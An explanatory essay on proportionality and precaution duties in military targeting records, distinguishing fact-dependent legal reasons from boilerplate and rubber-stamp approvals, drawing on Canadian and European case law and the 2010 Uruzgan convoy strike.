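# Boilerplate Proportionality Reasons and Rubber-Stamp Legal Reviews in Targeting Records

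## What a strike record says about the law, and what the law requires

A strike record is the set of papers and logs that a military makes before, during and after an attack, including the target file, the approvals, the chat messages, the video, and any later review of who died. It usually contains a legal annotation, an entry stating that the attack complies with the law of armed conflict or the force's rules of engagement (its own orders on when soldiers may use force), and why. Some of these entries weigh the facts. Others are boilerplate, stock wording that the writer would have used whatever the facts were, and the approval beneath them may be a rubber stamp, given without any review that could have led to refusal. Language models can now draft such entries, and they might either multiply empty reasons or help officers write fuller ones.

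The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law (IHL), regulates how parties fight, regardless of who started the war. Its main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The United States, the source of much of the public material on strikes, signed the protocol but never ratified it. It still has duties of proportionality and precaution under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, and these duties apply in civil wars as well as wars between states.

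### The rules on attack

An attacker may aim only at military objectives, which are enemy fighters and objects that contribute to the enemy's military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. An attack on a lawful target can kill civilians nearby without breaking the law, but the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I limits that harm. It prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage to civilian objects "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

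The proportionality rule concerns expected effects, so the attacker has to apply it before launching the weapon. The military advantage must be "concrete and direct", which includes destroying a rocket store but excludes the hope that bombing will push the enemy towards talks. Under the prevailing view, civilian harm includes indirect as well as direct harm, though lawyers disagree about how remote an effect can be and still count.

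Article 57 adds a set of precautions. An attacker must take constant care to spare civilians, and those who plan or decide on an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or keep it to a minimum;
- refrain from launching an attack that they expect to cause excessive harm;
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive;
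- give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit;
- pick the least dangerous target for civilians where several would bring a similar advantage.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account military and humanitarian considerations. Time, weather, terrain and available aircraft all affect what is feasible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) acknowledges that the meaning of these duties in practice "remains controversial in many cases", mostly because people disagree about what was feasible.

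Precautions and proportionality are separate duties. Suppose an attacker expects a strike to kill two civilians, and the target is valuable enough that those deaths would not be excessive. If waiting an hour would have spared both people without losing any military advantage, the attack still breaks Article 57. An annotation that deals only with proportionality therefore leaves out the duty to take precautions.

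No treaty sets a number for "excessive". Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and a target's value changes with circumstances: three ordinary soldiers doing a critical job may matter more than three senior officers in an administrative post. Wright, who served as a legal adviser to a commanding general in Iraq, began an article for military lawyers with this lack of clarity and argued that states need further institutional methods for assessing proportionality. Commanders have used numbers to determine who must approve a strike. In several recent US campaigns, a strike with an estimated civilian death toll above a set figure had to go to a higher headquarters. That figure is not a legal limit, since a strike can be excessive below it or lawful above it.

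Lawyers test the commander's judgment against that of a reasonable commander. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander does not pass this test merely by being sincere, or fail it by having private doubts. Facts that emerge only after the attack do not count for or against the commander.

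The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual has a similar rule. Under the 2023 revision, a commander may attack despite some doubt about the target if the decision is made in good faith, is based on the information available at the time and follows feasible steps to verify the target. The manual sets no standard of proof, so it does not settle how much doubt is too much. *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a post on Articles of War, the law-of-war blog of the US Military Academy at West Point, treats that question as the real difficulty for attacking forces. In *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), on the same blog, field artillery officer and law student Megan Ezekannagha argues that good faith not only protects commanders from being judged in hindsight but also implies a duty to consider relevant information that is within reach and usable.

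*The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* argues that a reasonable decision depends on a fair evaluation of the evidence: the quality of the sources and methods, the remaining uncertainties, and other possible explanations of what the analysts saw. If legality depends on what a commander knew and expected when making the decision, the best evidence is usually what somebody wrote down at the time.

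### One strike through its paperwork

Militaries distinguish deliberate strikes, which staff plan and vet in advance, from dynamic strikes, in which they find and attack a target within minutes or hours. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022) replaced "planned" and "immediate" with these terms to match allied doctrine. A deliberate strike leaves a fuller written record. In an invented example of one, the target is a warehouse at the edge of a town, and intelligence officers believe an armed group stores rockets in it.

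Analysts open a target file that gives a building's location, the reasons for thinking it is a military objective, and the sources for those reasons. The US manual lists possible precautions, which Articles of War reproduces. At this point, staff might review how reliable the information is, check the location against no-strike lists, review old approvals when circumstances change, and gather more information, for instance by observing the site with a drone. If the target were a person, the rules of engagement would normally require positive identification, meaning a set degree of certainty that the person is a lawful target.

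For the next entry, on civilians, analysts watch the warehouse and record how long they watched, at what hours, and who came and went. In this case they see a caretaker's family in a back room and a market across the road that closes at dusk.

A trained specialist then prepares the collateral damage estimate, a standard procedure for predicting civilian harm from a given weapon on a given target. The inputs include the weapon's blast and fragmentation, the construction of nearby buildings and the number of people likely to be inside at a given hour. The US method has five levels of increasing detail, and the specialist estimates casualties only at the fifth. A smaller bomb, a delayed fuse or a night attack can lower the estimate. The estimate does not cover the military advantage against which the harm must be weighed, so it cannot by itself show that the harm would not be excessive.

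The file now goes to a military lawyer. In the US forces this is a judge advocate, and a senior commander's chief legal adviser is the staff judge advocate. The lawyer's written advice is the most obvious legal annotation in the record, and it can range from a line reporting no legal objection to a memorandum of several pages. Planners may already have added a legal annotation of their own. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* has them ask whether the military advantage of striking a target outweighs the expected civilian loss. Article 51 of the treaty prohibits harm only when it is excessive, so an officer who copies the Air Force wording into a form has answered a slightly different question.

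The commander with authority over the strike decides and signs, and the lawyer advises but does not approve. A card that the US Army's Third Infantry Division used in the early 2000s shows this division of labour. The ICRC's *Populated Area Targeting Record* reproduces it from a 2004 conference paper. The card was for indirect fire, such as artillery, into populated areas or protected places. Its subtitle names military necessity, collateral damage and proportionality. The necessity part opens with the question "What are we shooting at and why?", followed by blanks for the time of the mission and its grid coordinates. A note at the top makes commanders responsible for assessing proportionality before they authorise fire, instructs them to seek legal advice, and directs copies to the staff judge advocate and other staff. A junior officer may fill in the blanks on such a form, and a lawyer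 may comment by radio or read the copy later, but the commander's name goes at the bottom.

The commander named in the record need not be a senior officer. As Articles of War points out, the US manual allows subordinates to make these judgments where a superior has given no contrary direction, and fast engagements depend on that. In a dynamic strike, the whole sequence takes only a few minutes of radio and chat. The legal annotation may be one typed line, or somebody may add it after the strike.

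During the attack, the staff keep a log of who cleared the strike, when the crew released the weapon and what the video showed. A first damage report follows, and for most strikes it is the last document in the file. If a resident, a journalist or a soldier reports civilian deaths, the US military makes a credibility assessment, an internal review of whether the strike more likely than not caused civilian casualties. A fuller investigation may follow.

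### What a full legal review contains

The public seldom sees real legal reviews. In November 2025, a group of former US military lawyers published a mock one to show what they look like. Maurer (2025), in *Hypothetical Legal Review of Narcotrafficking Strikes*, drafted the advice that a staff judge advocate "would and should have" given before the US strike of 2 September 2025 on a speedboat in the Caribbean. The strike killed eleven people, whom the government called members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. Maurer, a retired Army lieutenant colonel who teaches law, wrote the review as if the strike had not yet happened.

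Maurer's review shows what such a document needs. In it, Maurer advises a commander about a particular use of force that has not yet happened. The review applies real law to facts from public sources, and where those run out, Maurer states assumptions. Because the assumptions are stated openly, the commander can see which part of the advice would fail if one of them proved false.

A review of the warehouse strike, structured the same way, would list the sources that report the rockets and give the date of the latest report. It would label as an assumption that the group has not moved the rockets since. It would state what destroying them is expected to achieve, the estimated number of people at risk by day and by night, and why the planners chose a night attack with a small bomb. It would conclude that the strike is lawful only after the market closes, and only if a final look shows that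 the family has left the back room or that the expected harm to them is not excessive.

Maurer's review is one lawyer's illustration, prepared without the classified file or a commander waiting for an answer. It also covers the legal basis of an operation, which is a broader question than whether a particular building may be hit at a particular time. It is a fair guide to what a review should contain, but not to what a duty lawyer can write in twenty minutes. By the time it appeared, according to Maurer, US forces had carried out at least twenty-one similar strikes in about two months, killing at least 83 people, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had reportedly written a lengthy opinion that the campaign was lawful. Such an opinion does not replace a review of each strike, because someone still has to establish who is on a given boat and what the attack on it is expected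 to achieve. The former lawyers said they hoped readers would ask whether comparable analyses supported the real operations and, if not, why not.

### Whether anyone has to write the reasons down

Articles 51 and 57 do not require an attacker to record an assessment. The duties are to verify, choose, refrain, cancel and warn. Compliance depends on whether the commander weighed the facts properly, regardless of what the commander wrote or signed. Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, but it does not require a lawyer's note for every strike. Articles of War observes that there is also no general duty to assess the damage after each attack.

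The pressure to keep records comes from the duties to enforce the proportionality rule. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent and report breaches, and states must investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces. Those crimes include knowingly launching an attack that will cause excessive civilian harm. An investigator who has to establish what a commander expected needs a written record. This is a practical argument for written reasons, but it does not establish a legal requirement that they take any particular form.

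National rules go further. The Third Infantry Division's card required a written assessment as part of firing into a town. The United States also sets a low threshold for reporting a possible violation. Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's General Counsel, wrote in a memorandum on the law of war that a unit commander need not decide that a violation occurred, "only that credible information merits further review" (Ney, 2020). The New Zealand Defence Force (2021) issued an order setting a single procedure across the force for responding to reports of civilian harm. Scoop reported that the force described the order as a living document. Such rules take effect when somebody reports harm. They govern the review after a strike, and they can make earlier notes valuable but do not ensure that anyone took them.

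An officer who leaves a form blank may therefore be breaking an order without breaking the law of armed conflict. A complete form also does not prove that the attack was lawful.

### What a written reason is for

Writing out the reasons for a strike can make the decision more careful. A planner who has to state the advantage of hitting a warehouse may notice that the last report of rockets there is nine days old. This benefit comes before anyone else reads the entry, and it is lost if the planner uses wording prepared in advance.

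A written reason also informs a superior, who has not watched the video and may have ten minutes to read the file. The superior needs the facts behind the conclusion and any doubts about them. "Proportionality assessed" shows only that a subordinate was satisfied. If the record says "family of four in back room, strike after dusk, small warhead", the superior can question those details and could refuse the strike.

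The remaining use of an entry is in later review. An investigator can compare what the staff expected with what happened and assess, without relying on hindsight, whether the expectation was reasonable. If the entry gives no expectation, the investigator has to reconstruct one from interviews with people who now know the outcome and may have an interest in it.

These uses can conflict. Nasu (2025) distinguishes two ways of applying the law in war. Operational application uses training and supervision so that forces absorb the rules and act on them. In adjudicative application, outsiders evaluate an operation. Nasu argues that the two follow different logics. A reason written to guide a decision or brief a superior belongs to the operational side, where candour about doubt is helpful, but an adjudicator may read the same candour as an admission. An officer who writes with a future inquiry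 in mind therefore has a motive to omit doubts and repeat the words of the rule, which makes the entry less useful for the decision at hand.

### Which records become public

Governments classify most strike records because they can reveal sources, sensors and how weapons perform. Records become public through freedom-of-information lawsuits, official inquiries, leaks and briefings to legislators, nearly always because somebody has alleged that civilians died. The public record therefore omits most strikes that drew no complaint. For example, the journalist Azmat Khan sued the Pentagon and obtained more than 1,300 US military records, which are largely assessments of reported civilian casualties, written after the strikes.

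What staff wrote before a strike often survives only as a sentence in a later review. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) quotes one from a May 2022 executive summary about a US strike at Baghuz, Syria, in March 2019. The ground force commander had "received confirmation that no civilians were in the strike areas" and authorised the attack. The confirmation was wrong. Just after the bombs fell, someone typed into a secure chat, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." The summary does not give the words of the confirmation or say what anyone had looked at before offering it.

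A summary of this kind can make the original entry look more or less careful than it was, because the reviewer may have tidied up a thin entry or cut a careful one down to a line. A stock phrase in a released assessment is good evidence of how the reviewer wrote, but weaker evidence of what information the commander had before the strike.

Sometimes the public does not get even a summary. In November 2025, the US administration let members of Congress and their staff read the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on the boat strikes in a secure room, but continued to withhold it from everyone else (The Intercept, 2025). The legal advice on an individual attack is harder still to trace. After the first strike of 2 September, survivors clung to the overturned hull for about 45 minutes while Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, asked the command's staff judge advocate whether a second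 strike would be legal. The Intercept (2025) could not establish exactly what the lawyer said. Bradley later told legislators in a classified briefing that the lawyer had deemed the strike lawful, and a lawmaker who spoke anonymously made that account public.

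## How to tell a reason from boilerplate

The law does not prescribe any wording, so a reviewer has to judge from the entries in a strike record and the material around them whether anyone weighed the facts. Standard phrasing is weak evidence either way, because militaries train officers to use it and careful and careless officers may therefore write the same line.

### Templates, copied text, boilerplate and rubber stamps

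A template is a fixed form or wording with places for the facts of the case. Copied text is a passage taken from another document, such as an older target file or the strike request. Neither is necessarily boilerplate, because either can include the facts of the case. An Australian inquiry used the word "boilerplate" for soldiers' reports from Afghanistan. "Rubber stamp" describes how the approver acted, which may not show in the text.

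People often treat all four as a single fault, but each can occur without the others:

- An officer fills in a card that asks "What are we shooting at and why?" with "two mortars firing from behind the orchard wall". The card is a template, and the answer is a reason.
- A lawyer pastes an analyst's paragraph about a caretaker's family into the legal advice, because the paragraph is accurate and retyping it could introduce errors. The text is copied, but it concerns this strike.
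- A planner with no form to fill in composes a fresh sentence about the force's commitment to protecting civilians, and would have composed it for any target. The commander ignores it, reads the video log and sends the strike back for a longer look. The sentence is boilerplate, although nobody used a template, copied anything or rubber-stamped the strike.
- A commander signs a detailed four-page review without opening it. The approval is a rubber stamp, even though every line of the review depends on the facts.

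Length is a poor guide too. "Abort, child in frame" is short and standard, and it is a complete reason for not firing, because it gives the fact that settled the matter. The following invented paragraph is longer, and its author copied it from nowhere:

> "The command reviewed this engagement with great care. It weighed the military value of the target against the possible effects on the civilian population, gave proper attention to the humanitarian considerations that arise in operations of this kind, and concluded after full deliberation that the balance favoured action."

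A reader learns from it neither what the target is nor who lives near it.

### Three tests

The opposite of boilerplate is a fact-dependent reason, a written reason that would have been different if the relevant facts had been different. Three questions help a reviewer tell them apart.

- The transfer test: would the sentence still read as true in the record of another strike?
- The change test: would the writer have written something else had the facts been different?
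- The check test: does the sentence contain something that a reviewer could check and find false?

The change test is decisive because it restates the definition. It is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can rerun the strike with different facts, such as a family in the yard. A reviewer can instead look at other records from the same unit, earlier drafts, strikes the unit turned down, or a case in which the facts changed while the paperwork was still under way. For the transfer and check tests, a reviewer needs only the record itself, so they are a useful first screen, but either can mislead.

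"No civilians observed" would fit thousands of strikes, but it is still a fact-dependent reason in a unit whose officers type it only after a proper look. Specific details can also be irrelevant. "The strike on the building at this grid reference at 14:20 was proportionate" fits only one strike, and a reviewer could check the place and time, but neither has any bearing on proportionality. An invented detail is worse. "Village elders confirmed that all families had left" is also specific to one strike, but if the writer made it up, it didn't depend on anything that happened, although a reviewer might discover that by checking.

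The change test applies to the conclusion as well as the details. A form could pull in the correct grid reference, hour and casualty estimate for each strike and still end with "not excessive" every time.

### One strike, two annotations

Suppose intelligence officers suspect that an armed group keeps mortar rounds in a shed behind a farmhouse. A drone crew watches the place for twelve minutes in the early afternoon and sees nobody. The day before, another crew saw three children in the yard. The collateral damage estimate predicts two civilian deaths. An officer could write this:

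> "The target is a valid military objective and we have positive identification. We have taken all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm. Expected collateral damage is not excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The strike complies with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement."

Or, on the same facts, this:

> "Two sources reported mortar rounds in the shed. The later report is three days old. We watched for twelve minutes from 14:05 and saw nobody, but we could not see into the house. Three children were in the yard yesterday afternoon and we do not know where they are now. The estimate of two civilian deaths uses the standard figure for a house of this size and does not account for yesterday's sighting. Destroying the rounds should prevent tonight's expected fire on the bridge, where our engineers are working. We cannot watch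 for longer, because a truck is due at 15:00 to take the rounds to the firing position. We chose the smallest warhead that will go through the shed roof and will aim at the side away from the house. On these facts I assess the expected harm as not excessive. Cancel if anyone comes into the yard or if the truck has already left."

The shorter annotation would fit equally well in the file of a strike on a radio mast in another country. The officer could have written the same words if the crew had watched for ten hours, if nobody had ever seen the children, or if the estimate had been nine deaths. Its claims can still be wrong, since the shed might hold animal feed and the harm might be excessive, but the entry gives a reviewer no observation, source or figure to check.

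The longer annotation would be false in almost any other strike's record. The twelve minutes can be checked against the video log, the source reports are dated, and someone either reported a truck or didn't. If there had been only two minutes of video, the officer would have had to write a different entry. The instruction to cancel is the most telling line because the officer commits in advance to calling off the strike under specific circumstances.

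The extra detail also exposes a weakness, because the estimate is two deaths but the crew saw three children. A superior could ask why the estimate leaves them out and whether the officer would still accept the harm if all three were in the house, and might well refuse the strike. A fact-dependent reason can therefore be a bad reason, and an investigator may find against an officer partly because the officer was candid. Nor does such a reason prove that the officer was sincere, since someone who had already decided to strike could have gathered the same facts afterwards.

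### How much a stock phrase changes the odds

A reader learns little from an entry that hardly depends on the facts. Suppose civilians are present at 20% of targets, and officers in one unit write "no civilians observed" in 95% of the cases without civilians and 90% of the cases with them, perhaps because they hardly look. Out of 1,000 strikes, the phrase would appear in the records of 760 of the 800 without civilians and 180 of the 200 with them. Civilians would therefore be present in 180 of the 940 strikes recorded with the phrase, or about 19%, compared with 20% of all strikes.

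Officers in a second unit use the same phrase as often as the first unit when no civilians are present, but in only 10% of the cases with civilians. The phrase appears in 780 of the second unit's records, 20 of which involved civilians, so reading it lowers the chance that civilians were present to about 3%.

| How officers use "no civilians observed" | Records with the phrase, per 1,000 | Of those, civilians present | Chance of civilians if the phrase is there | Chance of civilians if it is missing |
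|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost every time | 940 | 180 | 19% | 33% |
| Mostly when nobody is there | 780 | 20 | 3% | 82% |

By Bayes' theorem, reading the phrase multiplies the odds that civilians were present by a ratio. That ratio is how often officers write the phrase when civilians are present, divided by how often they write it when civilians are absent. If the ratio is exactly 1, the phrase carries no information about whether civilians were present. The starting odds here are 1 to 4, or 0.25. In the first unit, the ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so the odds barely change. In the second, it is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, which cuts the odds to roughly 0.026.

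An audit of accuracy would not expose the first unit. Its phrase is correct in 760 of 940 records, about four in five, because most targets have no civilians nearby. Read literally, the phrase is true even when an officer never looked, since that officer observed no civilians.

A reader can't tell from a single record which unit produced it, because the words are identical. Telling the units apart takes a series of records, including some from strikes where civilians later turned out to have been present. Outsiders are badly placed to do this because released records come mostly from strikes that drew complaints. Those records give some idea of how often the phrase appears when civilians were present, but a much poorer idea of how often it appears when they were not.

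### Canadian rulings on stock refusals

Judges have dealt with stock reasons in the decisions of officials and lower courts for decades. Canada's leading judgment is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), a citizenship case in which the court reset the rules for reviewing officials' decisions. Canadian judges normally ask whether an official's decision was reasonable, rather than whether they would have made the same one. The court had justified this restraint by officials' greater expertise, but in *Vavilov* it relied instead on the legislature's choice to let officials decide. Seven justices set out the new approach, according to the court's *Case in Brief* (2019), while two wanted more deference to officials.

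Under the passages on reasons reproduced in caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review*, a defensible result is not enough. Where the law requires reasons, the official must use them to justify the decision, and a judge must be able to trace a line of analysis from the evidence to the conclusion. The court took a description of inadequate reasons from a 1990 article by Macdonald and Lametti, in which an official recites the statute, sums up each side's arguments and then announces a "peremptory conclusion". The shorter farmhouse annotation repeats the treaty and states a conclusion without even summarizing the arguments.

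Double Aspect's *Boilerplate in Decision-Making* (2022) concludes that officials with expertise should demonstrate it in their reasons, and that a "just trust us" attitude no longer suffices. Later courts have moved in that direction, holding that boilerplate is insufficient when it does not respond to the evidence or the arguments, as Administrative Law Matters' *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov* reports.

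Judges have had plenty of practice telling reasons from boilerplate in immigration refusals. Since 2018, Canadian officials have used Chinook, an Excel-based tool, to process a growing number of temporary visa applications. The Federal Court explained in *Mehrara* (2024) that one Chinook module arranges an applicant's details in columns and another offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can tailor. The officer starts from stock wording, unlike a user of newer software for drafting police reports, which composes the text itself.

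In two 2025 rulings, judges reached opposite results on very similar wording. In January, the Federal Court (2025) considered the case of Hengameh Rezvani Gilkolaei, an Iranian engineer whose application for a study permit had been refused in six boilerplate sentences. The only one with any real content stated that she had not shown how the programme would benefit her. The judge upheld the refusal. Her study plan was generic, she had sent no curriculum vitae, and her employer's letters did not explain why a promotion depended on a Canadian qualification. The judge wrote that the officer "was entitled to respond to boilerplate with boilerplate", but added that stock reasons might fail if they overlooked significant contrary evidence.

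In August, the Federal Court (2025) set aside an officer's refusal to let Imran Ilyas, a Pakistani entrepreneur, visit Canada to explore the market for an education business. The officer gave four sentences of reasons, and the only ground for doubting the trip was that its purpose was "insufficiently substantiated". The judge accepted that stock wording is not in itself an error. But Ilyas had sent financial documents and a letter about managing a school in Pakistan, and the officer had not explained why these fell short. Government lawyers suggested that the officer may have wanted itineraries. The judge replied that this might have been a valid reason if the officer had given it, and declined to supply it afterwards. The Federal Court of Appeal took the same position in a dispute involving Canadian Nuclear Laboratories. McCarthy Tétrault's *Back to Reasons First* quotes the court's holding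 that writing coherent reasons was the minister's job and not the court's, even if the minister's choice of site might have been defensible.

The two visa cases differ in the rest of the file. "Not shown" is close to a full answer to an application that shows nothing. Similarly, "no civilians observed" might be enough for a gun position in open desert after six hours of video, but not for the farmhouse, where the officer must address a sighting of three children. The January ruling does not settle the change test, however, because the judge could see that the stock sentence fitted a thin application but could not tell whether the officer would have written anything else about a full one.

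In *Khosravi* (2023), the Federal Court inferred that an officer had picked out a few facts about a student's application and ticked the boxes that matched them, which produced boilerplate and lost the gist of the application. Those reasons depended on some facts, but too few. A reviewer therefore has to apply the change test to the facts that matter. An annotation that varies with the weapon and the type of building, but never with the presence of children, fails the test.

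None of these cases establishes that Chinook made the reasons worse. The judge in *Khosravi* did not know whether the tool had caused the fault, and held only that using it did not relieve officers of the duty to consider the whole application. Ilyas argued that the software alone had made the decision, citing three file entries with the same timestamp to the second, but the judge found no evidence that it had. According to the immigration lawyers' association CILA, the court in *Mehrara* found the refusal unreasonable on grounds unrelated to the software.

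### Stereotyped reasons for detention in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights reviews the reasons that national judges give for detaining people before trial. According to its *Guide on Article 5 of the Convention* (2025), those reasons may not be abstract, general or stereotyped, and must refer to specific facts and to the detainee's own circumstances. National judges may adopt the specific points in the prosecution's request, so copying is not in itself a fault. If they leave out a ground that might have justified the detention, the Court will not add it for them.

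These detention cases come closer than most to a real change test, because national judges have to renew a detention every few months and a reviewer can see whether their wording changes when the facts do. In July 2026, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Case of Derevyanko and Tarasova v. Ukraine* (2026) on the detention of Anatoliy Derevyanko, who had acted as manager of a grain factory in Balakliya under Russian occupation. Ukrainian judges held him for more than nineteen months on a charge of collaboration, partly on the ground that he might influence witnesses. The last witness testified on 6 February 2024 and no further testimony was planned, but the trial court kept citing that risk. The European Court found that the detention had lacked relevant and sufficient reasons.

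The same judgment shows that a checkable detail is a safeguard only if someone checks it. In four decisions over eleven months, a Ukrainian appeal court repeated a paragraph that it attributed to *Letellier v. France*, a 1991 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Only the first of the paragraph's three sentences comes from *Letellier*. The other two, which call for "greater firmness" in assessing social values, appear in none of the European Court's judgments on detention. The European Court suspected that they were a loose paraphrase of a passage from a torture case. The paragraph passed the check test because anyone could have looked up the citation, but the appeal court kept repeating the mistake.

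The other applicant, Yuliya Tarasova, worked as a sales representative for a medicines company. A Kyiv court reasoned that she might influence witnesses until they testified at trial, because Ukrainian law generally requires testimony in person. This is a proper legal argument, but it fails the transfer test because it applies to practically every defendant awaiting trial. The Strasbourg court found that the Ukrainian courts had described the risks in general terms and had not considered her cooperation with investigators before her arrest.

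The European Court of Human Rights had reached a similar result in March 2026 in *Case of Kryuk v. Ukraine*. Two brothers, both former police officers, were on trial for robbery. After almost three years in custody they moved to round-the-clock house arrest, which the trial court extended three times, saying they might influence victims and witnesses. It never explained why that risk persisted. The European Court described the decisions as a "standard formula" that listed grounds without addressing the facts. In October 2020 the trial court did consider the brothers' circumstances. It noted that they had kept to the conditions and had homes, families and medical needs, and it relaxed the house arrest to nights only. Most of those facts had probably been true in August, when it used the formula.

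A stock sentence can also begin as a reason and turn into boilerplate. Turkish Minute's *ECtHR faults Turkey for prolonged detention of businessman jailed over Gülen links* reports a ruling on Cafer Tekin İpek, whom Turkish courts held for more than three years and eight months before conviction. The court accepted that grounds such as the risk of flight may justify detention early in a case, but not when courts repeat them as a formula for years. The same can happen in a target file. "Positive identification" may be a sound entry on Monday, after a day of surveillance, but may no longer be a reason by Friday if an officer has carried it forward without looking again.

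### The case for standard wording

Standard wording saves time. A crew with two minutes to decide cannot write a long explanation, and typing takes their attention off the screen. Standard wording also keeps records consistent. The rules of engagement define "positive identification", and if every officer described certainty in their own terms, a superior would have to guess whether a change in wording meant the facts had changed. Finally, an officer at the end of a long shift is less likely to forget the no-strike list if the form has a box for it.

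The invented numbers partly support this defence. In the unit that used "no civilians observed" with discipline, the chance that civilians were present fell from 20% to 3% when a record included the phrase, and its absence was a strong warning. New wording for each record would have taken longer to write and been harder to compare.

The strongest judicial support comes from a Bulgarian phone-tapping case. A judge had authorised taps on four suspects by signing a pre-drafted text that merely stated that the legal conditions were met. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *A decision authorising telephone tapping need not contain individualised reasons* (2023) explains that EU law allows this if the prosecutor's application was detailed and reasoned. By signing, the judge endorses the application's grounds, and it would be artificial to make the judge write them out again. The court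 also required that the suspects and any later court have access to both documents and be able to understand from them, easily and unambiguously, why the judge granted the authorisation in that case.

An entry of "no legal objection" at the bottom of a target file may be adequate if the file contains the reasons and is kept with that entry. A reviewer should therefore apply the tests to the whole file before calling any one entry boilerplate. The entry is inadequate if the supporting documents also consist of stock phrases, because then nobody has written down the reasoning.

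The defence also works better for standard questions than for standard answers. If the form includes a question such as "How long did you watch, and what could you not see?", officers can complete it quickly and are unlikely to overlook the question, but they still have to supply the facts. Printing "all feasible precautions taken" on the form saves a little more time but defeats the purpose of the entry. Officers eventually develop stock answers even to good questions as they learn which phrases get a strike approved, so a commander who wants entries that depend on the facts has to read them and sometimes send them back.

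### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Visa officers and judges must give reasons, and a court can set a decision aside, or find a violation of rights, because the reasons are inadequate. In Canada, an official who gives empty reasons loses in court even if the result is defensible. A commander has no duty to give reasons, so a defensible strike may be lawful even if its annotation is empty. The rule against supplying reasons afterwards does not apply to strikes either, since an investigator may interview the officers to learn their reasons. The three tests therefore measure the quality of a record and do not determine whether a strike was lawful.

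Ilyas won a fresh decision by a different officer, but a fresh decision cannot undo the bombing of a house. That is an argument for demanding better reasons beforehand, though in a dynamic strike there may be only minutes to write them. Secrecy is also an obstacle, because the Bulgarian solution depends on reading the authorisation alongside the application, and governments rarely release both of the equivalent documents for a strike.

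The most fundamental difference between these cases and a targeting decision is that nobody speaks for the people near the target. In *Vavilov*, the court held that officials must justify their use of power "not in the abstract, but to the individuals subject to it", a passage quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *The Vavilov Framework II*. Those individuals can respond. Derevyanko argued that the witnesses had moved away, and the Strasbourg court faulted the Ukrainian courts for not replying. A family in a farmhouse receives no reasons and submits no evidence, so the file may contain no argument or evidence that a stock phrase fails to address. That weakens any analogy with the study-permit ruling. A visa applicant has to make the case for admission and is responsible for a thin file, so a stock refusal may be a fair reply. In a strike, the attacker has the duty to verify the target, and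 the file may be thin because nobody looked for evidence.

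## Reports written to fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan

Outsiders can seldom compare the wording of a strike record with what the people who wrote it saw. Two sets of documents from the war in Afghanistan allow some comparison, both concerning forces operating in and around the southern province of Uruzgan. One includes a transcript of a drone crew's conversation before a strike, and the other comes from an official inquiry that could make soldiers testify.

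Most of these documents are engagement reports or the radio talk that preceded one. They are not proportionality assessments, because the soldiers reported that the people they killed were fighters, which left no reported civilian harm to weigh. The documents are good evidence of how required wording can replace facts about who someone was and what they were doing, but only indirect evidence about entries on excessive harm.

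### The Uruzgan convoy

At about three in the morning on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team landed near the village of Khod with 30 Afghan soldiers and police, looking for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. A few miles to the north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship noticed three vehicles driving towards the village. The vehicles carried about 30 civilians. They were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban have persecuted, and were travelling together and in the dark for safety.

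Several people then discussed what the vehicles were. The team's joint terminal attack controller, who coordinates aircraft from the ground, spoke for the team's commander. The crew of a Predator drone watched from an air base in Nevada, and image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video.

The US Defense Department released the investigation file in May 2011, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) keeps a copy in its database as *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011). The file includes a 76-page transcript of what the Predator crew said to each other and over the radio. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) analyses that transcript for Article 36, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on weapons.

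According to Holder, nobody in the transcript mentions the law of armed conflict. The Americans talked about their rules of engagement, which allowed the team to attack in self-defence if the vehicles showed "hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force. Since 2005, "imminent" had not necessarily meant immediate under the US rules. Holder argues that, in practice, the Americans set out to establish that the passengers had weapons, that they were men of fighting age, and that the vehicles were manoeuvring tactically. The Americans used "military-aged males" and "tactical manoeuvring", terms that do not appear in the rules, as shorthand for facts that would help to justify an attack.

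The controller had decided from the start that the vehicles were hostile. At 04:55, when told that the gunship crew was tracking them, the controller called the vehicles "bad" and said the team would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". The only link between the vehicles and the intercepted calls was that the vehicles were in the area. Eight minutes later the controller said, "I'm pretty sure we are covered", citing tactical manoeuvring and the radio calls.

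The controller first planned to have the gunship fire ahead of the vehicles to block their way. The gunship crew suggested that the Predator, which had a better camera, look first. The controller agreed and put off the blocking fire, explaining that the team "would really like to take out those trucks". About two minutes after finding the vehicles, the Predator pilot reported "definite tactical movement" but no identifiable weapons. Holder questions how anyone could have recognised tactical movement so quickly. But the pilot had heard the controller use a similar phrase a few minutes earlier.

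When no weapons appeared, the pilot said that such men wrapped them in their clothes so that nobody could identify them. He took the lack of a visible rifle as evidence of a hidden one. More than an hour into the surveillance, when the passengers stopped to pray, the crew and the screeners reported seeing weapons, although there were none.

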